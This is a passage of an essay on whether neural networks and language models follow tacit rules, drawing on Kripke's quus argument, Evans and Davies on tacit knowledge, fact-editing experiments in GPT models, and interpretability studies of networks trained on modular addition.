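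*Rethinking Evaluation* points out that other people keep correcting a speaker as new cases arise, while a model under test is scored against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. The difference is smaller for a model in daily use, because its users complain about its answers and its makers retrain it. It is harder to answer the paper's other point, that a community's practice can determine that 125 is right without showing what in the speaker, or the model, produced it.

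### One gate, two readings

A machine's physical states can also fail to settle which function it computes even when there are no new cases. For example, suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers usually let high stand for 1, but they could let it stand for 0.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
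|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The fourth column describes an AND gate and the fifth describes an OR gate, although the voltages are the same in both.

The effect carries over to larger circuits. If we swap the labels throughout the row of eight adders, an input that stood for x now stands for 255 − x. The output has nine digits, counting the last carry, so an output that stood for z now stands for 511 − z. The voltages that represented 3 + 1 = 4 now represent inputs of 252 and 254 and an output of 507, which is one more than the sum of the inputs. The same holds for every pair of inputs, because (255 − x) + (255 − y) + 1 = 511 − (x + y). The circuit that adds two numbers under the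 usual labels therefore computes their sum plus one under the swapped labels.

This problem differs from the quus problem. Plus and quus use the same labels but give different answers to 68 + 57, so anyone who can enter that sum can see which answer the machine gives. The sceptic then has to rely on sums that nobody has tried. With the gate, we have tried all four cases and both descriptions fit every voltage, so choosing between them takes a decision about labels rather than more tests. In practice, the keyboard and display fix the labels. If the key marked 3 produces one pattern of voltages and the display turns another into the numeral 4, we cannot read those patterns however we like.

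Language models have something similar for their inputs and outputs, because ordinary software converts input text into numbers and output numbers into text. The activations in between have no such labels, so researchers have to supply an alignment map specifying which activations stand for what. Hilary Putnam argued that with enough freedom in the labelling, anything implements any program.

### Models that stop adding

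*Rethinking Evaluation*, by Barman, Naim and Asher, uses quus to explain what happens when language models are given longer sums than they were trained on. They report that models trained on numbers up to a certain length were almost perfect within that length, but that their performance collapsed beyond it. They tried six remedies from the literature, and several let the models handle somewhat longer numbers before performance collapsed, but none prevented the collapse.

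They also gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits it got 39 right. Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, fell from 82 to none. These models are well behind the best current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how far language models in general can add. But Qwen3-32B got 66 five-digit sums right without following the rule correctly, so a right answer is poor evidence that a model has executed the rule it was given.

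The paper says that the plus and quus problem predicts the collapse. I would not put it that way if the sceptic's argument is the one Kripke gave, because that argument doesn't predict performance and applies just as well to a model that adds perfectly at every length anyone tries. The collapse is ordinary evidence that these models did not learn a procedure that works at any length. Kripke's argument adds that we can describe the collapse in two ways that predict the same outputs. We can say that the model adds but makes mistakes beyond its training length, or that it computes, without mistakes, a function that departs from addition at that length.

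Demichelis draws a more sweeping conclusion from Quine and Wittgenstein, that we can never fully explain the rules behind a neural network's output. He compares the network to Quine's linguist, who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and cannot tell whether the word refers to the rabbit, its ears or something else. His wolf example does not support such a strong conclusion. Someone can find out whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow by showing it a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield, even though the training photographs could not have taught it the difference.

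### What inspecting the weights can rule out

Experiments like that one test new inputs, but examining the inside of the machine can sometimes settle how it will respond to many inputs at once. Feser's *kripke contra computationalism* (2012) set out Kripke's argument for general readers. A later blog post, *Feser on Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), objected that besides watching inputs and outputs, we can inspect the machine's structure and use the laws of physics to predict what it will do.

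For the row of adders, this objection is correct. A machine that quadds needs some part that detects a number of 57 or more and switches the output to 5. The row has eight columns of the same gates and no such part, so its wiring rules out an exception at 57. An engineer can use the wiring alone to work out the answers to all 65,536 pairs of inputs, including pairs nobody has ever entered.

A network's weights, together with the software that runs them, also determine its output for every input it can take. Finding an exception is harder in a network, because many weights may contribute to it and no single part may correspond to "57 or more". But it is the same kind of task, and a researcher who understood the whole mechanism could predict where the network would stop adding.

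The sceptic can continue by moving the change to numbers too large for the machine to take in, where its structure implies nothing unless we say how to extend it. An engineer would extend the row with more columns of the same kind, but the sceptic can describe an extension that also adds a switch. Or he can leave the change at 57 and say that the machine is a defective quadder, because the factory forgot to install the switch. Inspection would find the same gates in a working adder and in this defective quadder. In *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (2018), Buechner considers the objection that a diagnostic tool could decide the matter, but his argument allows one physical process to be normal operation for one function and a breakdown for another, so an accurate report of the process would not settle which function the machine computes.

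Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, face this problem when they talk about representations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it can misrepresent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost matches a circuit but treats two inputs as the same when the circuit would distinguish them. We can say that the network misrepresents those inputs, and that this helps to explain its wrong answer, but only relative to a circuit that distinguishes them. Compared with a circuit that also treats the two inputs as the same, the network makes no error.

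Some philosophers think the gap goes deeper in people. *Quadders and Zombies* (2024) argues that there could be physical duplicates of us who mean quaddition by "plus". If so, even a complete inspection of a brain would not reveal what its owner means. We can explain what the row of adders does without settling that. It shows 125 for 68 + 57 because, in binary, the two numbers never have a 1 in the same column, so nothing is carried and every 1 passes straight to the output. That explanation is equally good if the factory wanted a quadder, although 125 would then be a mistake by the factory's standard.

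## When a network has a rule that is written nowhere in it

The row of eight adders carries digits by a tacit rule, and an engineer can point to the wires that carry them. Brains and trained networks have no wires with such an obvious job, so Quine's doubt about unstated grammars applies to them too. If two sets of rules fit a system's behaviour equally well, it is unclear what makes one of them the system's own.

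Quine thought nobody would dispute that speakers have some habit of building sentences out of parts, since they have no limit on the sentences they can build and can't have learned each one separately. He doubted the further claim that speakers unconsciously favour one system of rules over another that yields the same sentences. If any rival system would be hopelessly complicated, as a linguist might reply, then grammarians could go on choosing the simplest system, as they always had, and the claim about speakers' minds would add nothing. The claim adds something only if some rivals are about equally manageable, and experience with axiom systems in mathematics suggests that such rivals exist. Quine left open that the claim might be true, but he wanted a test that tied it to something observable beyond which sentences speakers accept.

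### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

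One theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty, one for each name and each predicate, plus the principle that a sentence is true if the person named has the property that the predicate expresses. Together with this principle, the axioms "'a' stands for John" and "'F' applies to bald things" imply that "Fa" is true if John is bald. Both theories give the same meanings to all 100 sentences, so anyone who understands the language fits both.

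Evans looked for the difference in the causes of a speaker's understanding. If she tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory, one state helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing "a", another her understanding of every sentence containing "F", and so on. If she has memorised the sentences from a phrase book, she has 100 separate states, and only the list describes her. Martin Davies, who developed this answer in a series of papers, called a state shared across sentences a causal common factor. On his view, a theory should mirror the speaker's causal structure, so that wherever it uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state helps produce her understanding of all of them.

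Suppose a neuroscientist could find the first speaker's state for "a" and change it to connect the name with Kate instead of John. In the phrase-book speaker, the nearest equivalent is to change the state for one sentence, "Fa".

| Sentence | Meaning before | Shared states, after changing "a" | Phrase book, after changing "Fa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa | John is bald | Kate is bald | Kate is bald |
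| Ga | John is happy | Kate is happy | John is happy |
| Fb | Harry is bald | Harry is bald | Harry is bald |
| Gb | Harry is happy | Harry is happy | Harry is happy |

Before the experiment, both speakers give the right meaning for all 100 sentences. In the speaker with shared states, one change alters only the ten sentences that contain "a". In the phrase-book speaker, each change alters one sentence, so the neuroscientist would need ten changes to alter the same ten.

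Evans thought we could get this kind of evidence without looking inside anyone's brain. A learner with shared states who knows "Fa", "Fb" and "Ga" should understand "Gb" the first time she hears it, because she already has a state for "G" and one for "b". A phrase-book learner would have to learn "Gb" separately. Brain damage could show the same difference, since a speaker with shared states might lose all ten sentences containing "a" at once. These differences are observable and go beyond which sentences a speaker accepts, so they meet Quine's demand.

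Evans's test has to be extended to answer Quine's hardest case. Quine had already agreed that nobody learns a language sentence by sentence. He was asking about two grammars that both build sentences from parts but group the parts differently. For example, one grammar might divide "John met Mary" into "John" and "met Mary", and another into "John met" and "Mary". If the first grammar guides the speaker, she should have a state for "met Mary" that is involved in understanding both "John met Mary" and "Harry met Mary". Altering it should change how she understands both sentences but not "John met Kate". If the second grammar guides her, altering a state for "John met" should affect "John met Mary" and "John met Kate" but not "Harry met Mary". She might have neither state, in which case Quine's suspicion would be correct about her.

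The test gives better evidence of how many axioms there are than of what they mean. One theory may have the axiom that "a" stands for John, while another may have the axiom that a sentence containing "a" is true if John has the property the sentence's predicate expresses. Both theories have one axiom for the name, so both predict the results in the table.

Wright (1986) points out that if axioms describe a speaker's dispositions in Evans's way, the form of a theory of meaning has to depend on the causal structure of physical states, presumably in her nervous system. Philosophers who hoped to work out such a theory from what people say and understand may find this unwelcome. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) sets out three criticisms that Wright made of Evans, and Davies's replies. It defends the requirement that a theory mirror the speaker's causal structure, and argues that Wright's alternative assumes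 the same requirement. For a neural network, the dependence on physical facts is an advantage, because researchers can change any activation.

Johnson and Lepore (2004) describe three levels: the grammar, the speaker's way of representing it, and the physical state that realises the representation. A correct theory at one level does not determine which theory is correct at the level below. This does not count against Evans and Davies, because they reason in the opposite direction, using facts about physical causes to choose between theories of what the speaker knows.

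"Knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the test finds. Evans contrasted a person who believes that a substance is poisonous with a rat that merely avoids it. The person can use the belief for many purposes, such as warning a friend or murdering an enemy, but the rat's state only makes it avoid the substance. The state for "a" is more like the rat's, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences. Even so, Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available. The state can explain why the speaker understands ten sentences in a related way, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

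### Davies's three conditions

Davies turned to neural networks in *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989) and *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge of a rule. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) explains these conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin".

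Davies's condition of semantic description requires the network's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Budding thinks language models meet this condition because their inputs and outputs are words, which refer to things by ordinary convention. Describing inputs by their meaning also reveals patterns among them. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" are worded differently but are about the same fact.

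Causal systematicity requires a network's processing to match a pattern in its behaviour. All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower's location should lead to "Paris" through one causal common factor, and those about the Brandenburg Gate should lead to "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorised each prompt would have a separate route for each, even if its answers were all correct. Systematicity is always relative to a pattern, so a network may be systematic about the Eiffel Tower without being systematic about towers in general.

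The remaining condition is syntactic structure. Davies used "syntactic" for the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, a sense that has little to do with grammar. Inputs that share a meaning must also share a property of this kind, or nothing would send them all to the same mechanism. In a coin-sorting machine, for example, a coin's diameter determines which slot it falls through. The machine cannot detect what a coin is worth, but it sorts coins by value because all coins of one value have the same diameter.

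### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a tin

Davies concluded that networks with distributed representations do not meet the condition of syntactic structure. In a distributed representation, many units together stand for a thing, and each unit also helps to represent other things. He relied on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's description of such networks in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988).

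Smolensky asked what pattern of activations would represent coffee. In a network that represents a cup of coffee, the units might stand for details such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown surface touching porcelain. Removing the units that would also be active for an empty cup leaves a pattern for coffee, but only for coffee in a cup. Coffee as dry granules in a tin or as berries on a bush would have a different pattern. These patterns overlap the way features do among family members, but no single pattern has to be present whenever the network represents coffee.

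Smolensky distinguished two levels of description. At the conceptual level, we talk about coffee and cups, and state rules such as "coffee keeps people awake". At the subconceptual level, we talk about the activations of units that stand for much finer details. A conventional program manipulates symbols for the concepts its programmer uses, while a network operates on the finer details. Smolensky called this difference a shift of dimension. He held that precise laws describe the network only at the subconceptual level, and that conceptual rules are approximations.

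Davies argues that a tacit rule about coffee needs a mechanism that is at work in every case involving coffee, and that something common to those inputs has to engage it. If the pattern for coffee changes with the context, the inputs have nothing in common that could engage such a mechanism, so the network has neither the mechanism nor the tacit rule.

The inference from "no common pattern" to "nothing in common" needs the most scrutiny. Suppose three units represent coffee, with activations of (1, 1, 0) for coffee in a cup, (0, 1, 1) for coffee in a tin and (1, 0, 1) for coffee on a bush. No unit is active in all three cases. A unit in the next layer could sum the three activations and switch on when the total is above 1.5. Each coffee pattern totals 2, so the unit switches on every time. If tea produces (1, 0, 0), the total is 1 and the unit stays off. Everything the network does about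 coffee could go through this one unit. The three inputs would then share a property that determines their effects, a total above 1.5, even though they share no pattern.

Davies could object that this property is too thin to count as syntactic. But Schröder argued in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is in fact thin. Schröder was disputing a different conclusion of Davies's, that causally systematic thinking requires a language of thought, meaning symbols in the head that combine as words do. In the three-unit network, the coffee patterns share a total but contain no symbol for coffee, which shows how a thin property could fall short of a language of thought.

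Schröder also objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, since both lack causal systematicity. This grouping seems wrong, because the same weights in a network help produce many different answers. Schröder proposed a revised notion of causal systematicity and linked it to the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. Copper, for instance, conducts both electricity and heat mainly because some of its electrons are free to move. He added that a tacit rule might be psychologically real even if it has no causal effects of its own.

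Networks differ from tables in this respect, but that doesn't mean they have rules. If every weight helps to produce every answer, the whole set of weights is shared by the answers about coffee, tea and everything else, so it can't explain why the answers about coffee go together. A rule about coffee would have to affect the answers about coffee without changing most of the others.

*Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* (1998), a doctoral dissertation, rejected the common view that networks differ from older models of the mind by having no explicit rules. It argued that the rules that networks could not implement were tacit ones, as it defined the term.

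### Nearness in place of a shared pattern

Budding accepts Davies's first two conditions but thinks the condition of syntactic structure is too strict for language models. She instead requires only that inputs with similar meanings be close together in the model's internal space. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Two embeddings are close when their numbers are similar, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to have close embeddings. Budding argues that this closeness is enough to steer similar inputs towards similar processing, so a common factor can handle them all without their sharing an identical state.

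Her reply is stronger for some layers of a model than for others. She describes an embedding as containing information about a word's context, but in transformers such as GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the first layer gives a token the same vector wherever it appears. Attention heads add information from earlier positions later. The token for "coffee" therefore enters the model in the same state in every sentence, and Davies said such networks lack a shared state of this kind. His problem returns in the middle layers, where the vector depends on the surrounding words. It also arises when inputs refer to the same thing in different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that opened in Paris in 1889". In these cases, the model's states can at most be close to each other, not identical.

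Nearness does not guarantee a common factor, either. A program could store a thousand questions, each with its own answer, and answer a new question by finding the closest stored one. It would treat similar questions alike. But if someone changed one stored answer, the change would affect only new questions closest to that entry, and other phrasings of the same question would still get the old answer. Two nearby inputs can also get different answers when a boundary runs between them. Budding recognises that the weaker condition is only part of the case, and turns to an experiment in which researchers edited facts inside a model to find out whether common factors exist.

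### Moving the Eiffel Tower

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment, which used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are small and old by present standards. The researchers first looked for the activations that matter when a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle". They then restore one internal activation at a time to its value from a normal run. If the probability recovers, that activation carried information the model needed. Over about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by about 19 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in the middle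 layers, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in this example), could recover nearly 9 of those points.

Most of the effect there came from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with the attention layers in a transformer and process each position in the text separately. The researchers suggested that MLP layers work as a memory, in which a pattern representing the subject serves as a key and the layer outputs a value, a pattern representing facts about the subject.

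In the second part of the study, they tried to rewrite the memory. The part of the layer that they edited is a table of weights, W, which turns a key k into a value Wk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they took the key k\* for the tower and computed a new value v\* that would make the model answer "Rome". They then changed the weights to

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*),

where u is a direction that depends on k\* and on the keys the layer usually receives. For the tower's own key, the two uᵀk\* terms cancel and W′k\* is exactly v\*. For any other key k, the value moves by the fraction uᵀk / uᵀk\* of the full change.

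Suppose, for simplicity, that keys have only two numbers, that u equals k\*, and that the tower's key is (1, 0). A differently worded prompt about the tower with the key (0.9, 0.1) gets 90 per cent of the change, and a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate with the key (0.1, 0.9) gets 10 per cent. The edit spreads to other inputs in proportion to how closely their keys align with the tower's, much as we would expect from Budding's weaker condition.

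Meng and colleagues tested thousands of edits in GPT-2 XL, counting an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Practically all the edits succeeded with the original wording, and about 96 per cent succeeded with paraphrases. They also checked prompts about related subjects, for instance whether the Louvre was still in Paris. The right answer was more probable on about 75 per cent of these, compared with 78 per cent before the edits. Ordinary retraining on the new fact carried over to about 88 per cent of paraphrases but lowered the score for related subjects to about 40 per cent.

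Budding compares these results with what causal systematicity predicts. In a fully systematic model, changing a common factor for one fact would change every answer that depends on that fact and no others, so both scores would be perfect. The actual scores are lower, but she considers them good preliminary evidence that the edited layers act as common factors. The contrast with retraining supports her view, because only the direct edit was both general and specific.

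### What a successful edit shows

The experiment's design makes some of that generality less surprising. In a GPT model, the activations at "Tower" cannot depend on any text that comes after it. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" therefore give exactly the same key, and the edited layer must return the same new value for both. The test also shows that later layers use that value in a similar way under different wordings. Paraphrases with different text before the subject are a harder test, since their keys can differ.

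It is also unclear whether editing changes the place where the model stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using the same kind of edits. Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing had the largest effect, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. Once the researchers knew which layer they were editing, the tracing result was almost no further help in predicting whether the edit would succeed, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. Tracing may therefore not be a reliable way to locate a common factor, as Budding acknowledges.

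If every driver to the coast goes through the same three towns, a diversion in any one of them will send all the drivers somewhere else. The diversion's success shows that the drivers pass through that town, but not that they decided there to go to the coast. Similarly, an edited layer can add a signal for "Rome" that overrides what other layers have contributed about Paris.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) concluded that a successful edit by itself gives little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. They studied a case in which edits to selected attention heads made a model more truthful, and found that the best possible edits to randomly chosen heads worked about as well.

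This weakens the evidence about location more than it weakens Budding's argument. Davies requires a common factor, but it need not be in one layer. If one change anywhere along the route redirects nearly all the paraphrases, they must have something in common at that point. However, an edit can give several routes a common influence they lacked before. A better test would disturb an existing state without inserting a new answer, then check whether the answers to all the paraphrases fail together.

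The edits also carry over to some consequences of a fact much less reliably than to its paraphrases. In an example Budding cites, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. But when Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested such consequences systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, the leading editing methods often failed to produce them. For example, if an edit gives Johnny Depp a son called Jack, Jack should also become Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A person who learned that the tower had moved would draw many of these conclusions, so the edited layer cannot be the common factor for everything that follows from the fact.

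A further difficulty with calling what the edits reveal a rule is that the network may still store each fact separately. Suppose the phrase-book speaker can recognise each of her 100 sentences in several accents. All the pronunciations of "Fa" now lead to one state, so changing that state changes her response to all of them. She is causally systematic about accents, but she still has 100 separate entries and no state for "a". Similarly, the paraphrase tests suggest that many wordings lead to one stored fact about the Eiffel Tower, but the model could still have a separate entry for every landmark. Budding counts representations of facts as semantic rules when they play a causal role in behaviour. To show something closer to the twenty-axiom theory, researchers would have to find a state or mechanism for "is located in" that works for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the Brandenburg Gate alike.

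### When the rule is only nearly right

Budding suggests two reasons why the editing scores are not perfect. Some edits may have missed the common factor. Or the same units may help represent different things, so that the factors overlap and no change affects one fact alone. The second possibility brings us back to Smolensky's claim that rules stated in terms of concepts are only approximately true of a network. There are at least three ways to understand such a rule, and they predict different results when someone intervenes on the network.

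The network may have the rule along with some exceptions. English speakers say "walked" and "talked", but "went". A system could produce these forms with one mechanism that adds "-ed" and a separate entry for "go" that blocks it. Removing the entry would then produce "goed", which small children do say, while damaging the mechanism would affect all the regular verbs but not "went". The exceptions have separate causes, and the rule still explains the other cases just as well.

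The rule may instead be true at a coarser level of description. Smolensky's example was a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as whether the current falls when a resistance increases. Ohm's law is not stored in the network. Its connections each have a small influence, and together they push the units towards mutually consistent values. The network gives the answer that Ohm's law requires if the question is well posed and it has unlimited time to settle. It may give a different answer if it has too little time, and if the information is contradictory, it settles on an answer that violates as few of the constraints as possible. Smolensky compared the rule to Newton's mechanics and the description of the units to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws explain why a ball lands where it does, even though they are not exactly true.

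In this network, the same process produces both right and wrong answers, so there is no separate entry to remove. The rule explains the answers as long as the network has a clear question and enough time. We need the finer description to predict what happens outside those conditions.

The third possibility is that the network has no such rule, and its answers agree with one for other reasons. David Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) built a network that learned to turn the sounds of English verbs into the sounds of their past tenses. It handled many new regular verbs correctly, but Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) pointed out that it turned "mail" into "membled". Someone applying the rule "add -ed" might wrongly say "goed", but would not say "membled". This error suggests that the network was combining associations between sounds, and that even its correct answers did not come from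 a step that copies the verb and adds an ending. The rule may still be a good coarse description of most of the network's output, but a description that only summarises the output is a case of fitting. To show guidance, a defender of the rule would need to find a change inside the network that affects the ending of regular verbs in general.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that everyday psychological laws hold only "other things being equal", in a way that physical laws do not, and that no list of their exceptions could be complete. For example, someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge will usually go and get it, but she may remember a promise or notice that her guest wants it more. *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* argues that Horgan and Tienson did not make a persuasive case for this difference between psychological and physical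 laws. If they were right, no short rule with a short list of exceptions would describe a network that behaved like a person, and the coarser kind of description might be the best available.

Approximate rules also make it harder to say which rule a network has. Suppose a network gives the right meaning for 90 of Evans's 100 sentences. The correct theory then matches the network's answers on 90 sentences, but a rival rule could match just as many while disagreeing with the correct theory on as many as 20. It would match the network on the 10 sentences the network gets wrong and differ from it on 10 that the network gets right. An intervention can still favour one of the two rules. If changing a single state alters the network's answers for nearly all the sentences with "a" and hardly any others, that supports a theory with an axiom for "a", even though the network sometimes gets those sentences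 wrong.

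## Small networks that learn one exact procedure

More than one rule could explain a network that gets only 90 of Evans's 100 sentences right. The best case for a rule-based explanation is therefore a network that gets nearly every answer right on a task small enough for someone to check them all. Researchers have trained many such networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7.

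Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on all the rest, and it eventually got almost all of those right. Kripke's sceptic relies on sums that nobody has tried, but here every sum had been tried. The open question was how the network arrived at its answers.

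### Addition as rotation

The network received each number as a separate symbol, so the input contained no information that 5 comes after 4. During training, the network learned a vector for each number. These vectors place the numbers around circles, and the trained network adds two numbers by combining their angles.

With a modulus of 7, the circle has seven places, about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Adding the angles gives 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the place of the number 2.

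The network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The number 5 has coordinates (cosine, then sine) of (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 has coordinates of (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is the position of 2 on the circle.

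The network then gives every possible answer c a score, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), where p is the modulus. The whole number k is the frequency, which says how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
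|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, 2 gets the highest score, but it leads 1 and 3 by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises that lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Extra frequencies matter more with the larger modulus. On a circle of 113 places with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a little noise could change which answer scores highest. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

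### Evidence from weights and removals

The researchers found these frequencies with Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves. The learned vectors contained only six frequencies of non-negligible size, whereas a table of unrelated vectors would contain every frequency. Later parts of the network used five of the six. The activations of the MLP neurons contained the expected values of cos(2πk(a + b)/113) and sin(2πk(a + b)/113), which accounted for more than 90 per cent of the activations' variation along the directions that the output weights use. The scoring formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

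To check that the network used these waves, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation. Without the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing the other frequencies, about 95 per cent of the total, slightly improved its performance. The researchers mostly measured performance by the loss, the error that training reduces, because accuracy is insensitive to small changes when nearly every answer is right. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change.

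The removals are the strongest part of the case. Each frequency contributes to every sum, so it is a causal common factor in Davies's sense, and the procedure predicts which removals should do damage. The formulas leave about 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. A second procedure could have been responsible for this remainder, but the network did better when the remainder was removed, so it was probably noise.

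The same network began as something like a lookup table. It soon got all its training sums right but still failed on new ones, and its accuracy on new sums jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies at different stages and tested the network on its training sums. Early on, the removal made little difference. From about 1,400 passes to 9,400, it did more and more damage, even though the intact network still answered those sums as well as before. The same answers were coming to depend on a different mechanism. Training then removed what was left of the memorised answers, partly because it included a penalty on large weights. Without this or a similar penalty, the networks never made the jump.

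### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that training a network on modular addition does not determine which procedure it learns. They called the procedure above the clock and described another, the pizza, which also places numbers on a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

Modulo 7, 5 + 4 makes 2, and the point halfway between 5 and 4 lies inside the circle at an angle of 231.4 degrees. The pairs 6 + 3, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 also make 2. Their midpoints are at different distances from the centre, and those of 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are on the opposite side of it, but all four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from which line the midpoint is on.

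The two procedures need different operations. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which are easy to build from units that replace negative numbers with zero. The pizza also has a weakness. If two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Its score for an answer is therefore the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which is small for such pairs. With k = 1, the right answer gets these scores:

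| Sum, modulo 7 | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Without noise, both procedures always give the right answer, but the scores behind the answers can show which one a network uses. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a network whose attention was fixed to give every position the same weight. Both networks added modulo 59. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two inputs, as expected from the pizza procedure, and it depended much less on that distance in the standard transformer.

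They then cut the network with fixed attention down to a single circle. Its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely when the inputs were certain distances apart. When they did the same to the standard network, its accuracy did not depend on the distance. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. With three circles, the standard network got every sum right, while the fixed-attention network got 91 per cent right. Combining circles makes up for the pizza method's weakness with opposite numbers, because two numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

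As the researchers gradually moved from fixed to standard attention, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and some may have used a mixture. Many fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that mastered the task passed a strict test for circular vectors, and among networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. The circle is clearly common, but Zhong and colleagues' figures are a reason not to assume that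 an unexamined network uses it.

### Whether any network is a clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question the contrast between clock and pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they argue that networks with standard attention and those with fixed attention use the same procedure, and that the clock does not arise naturally in training.

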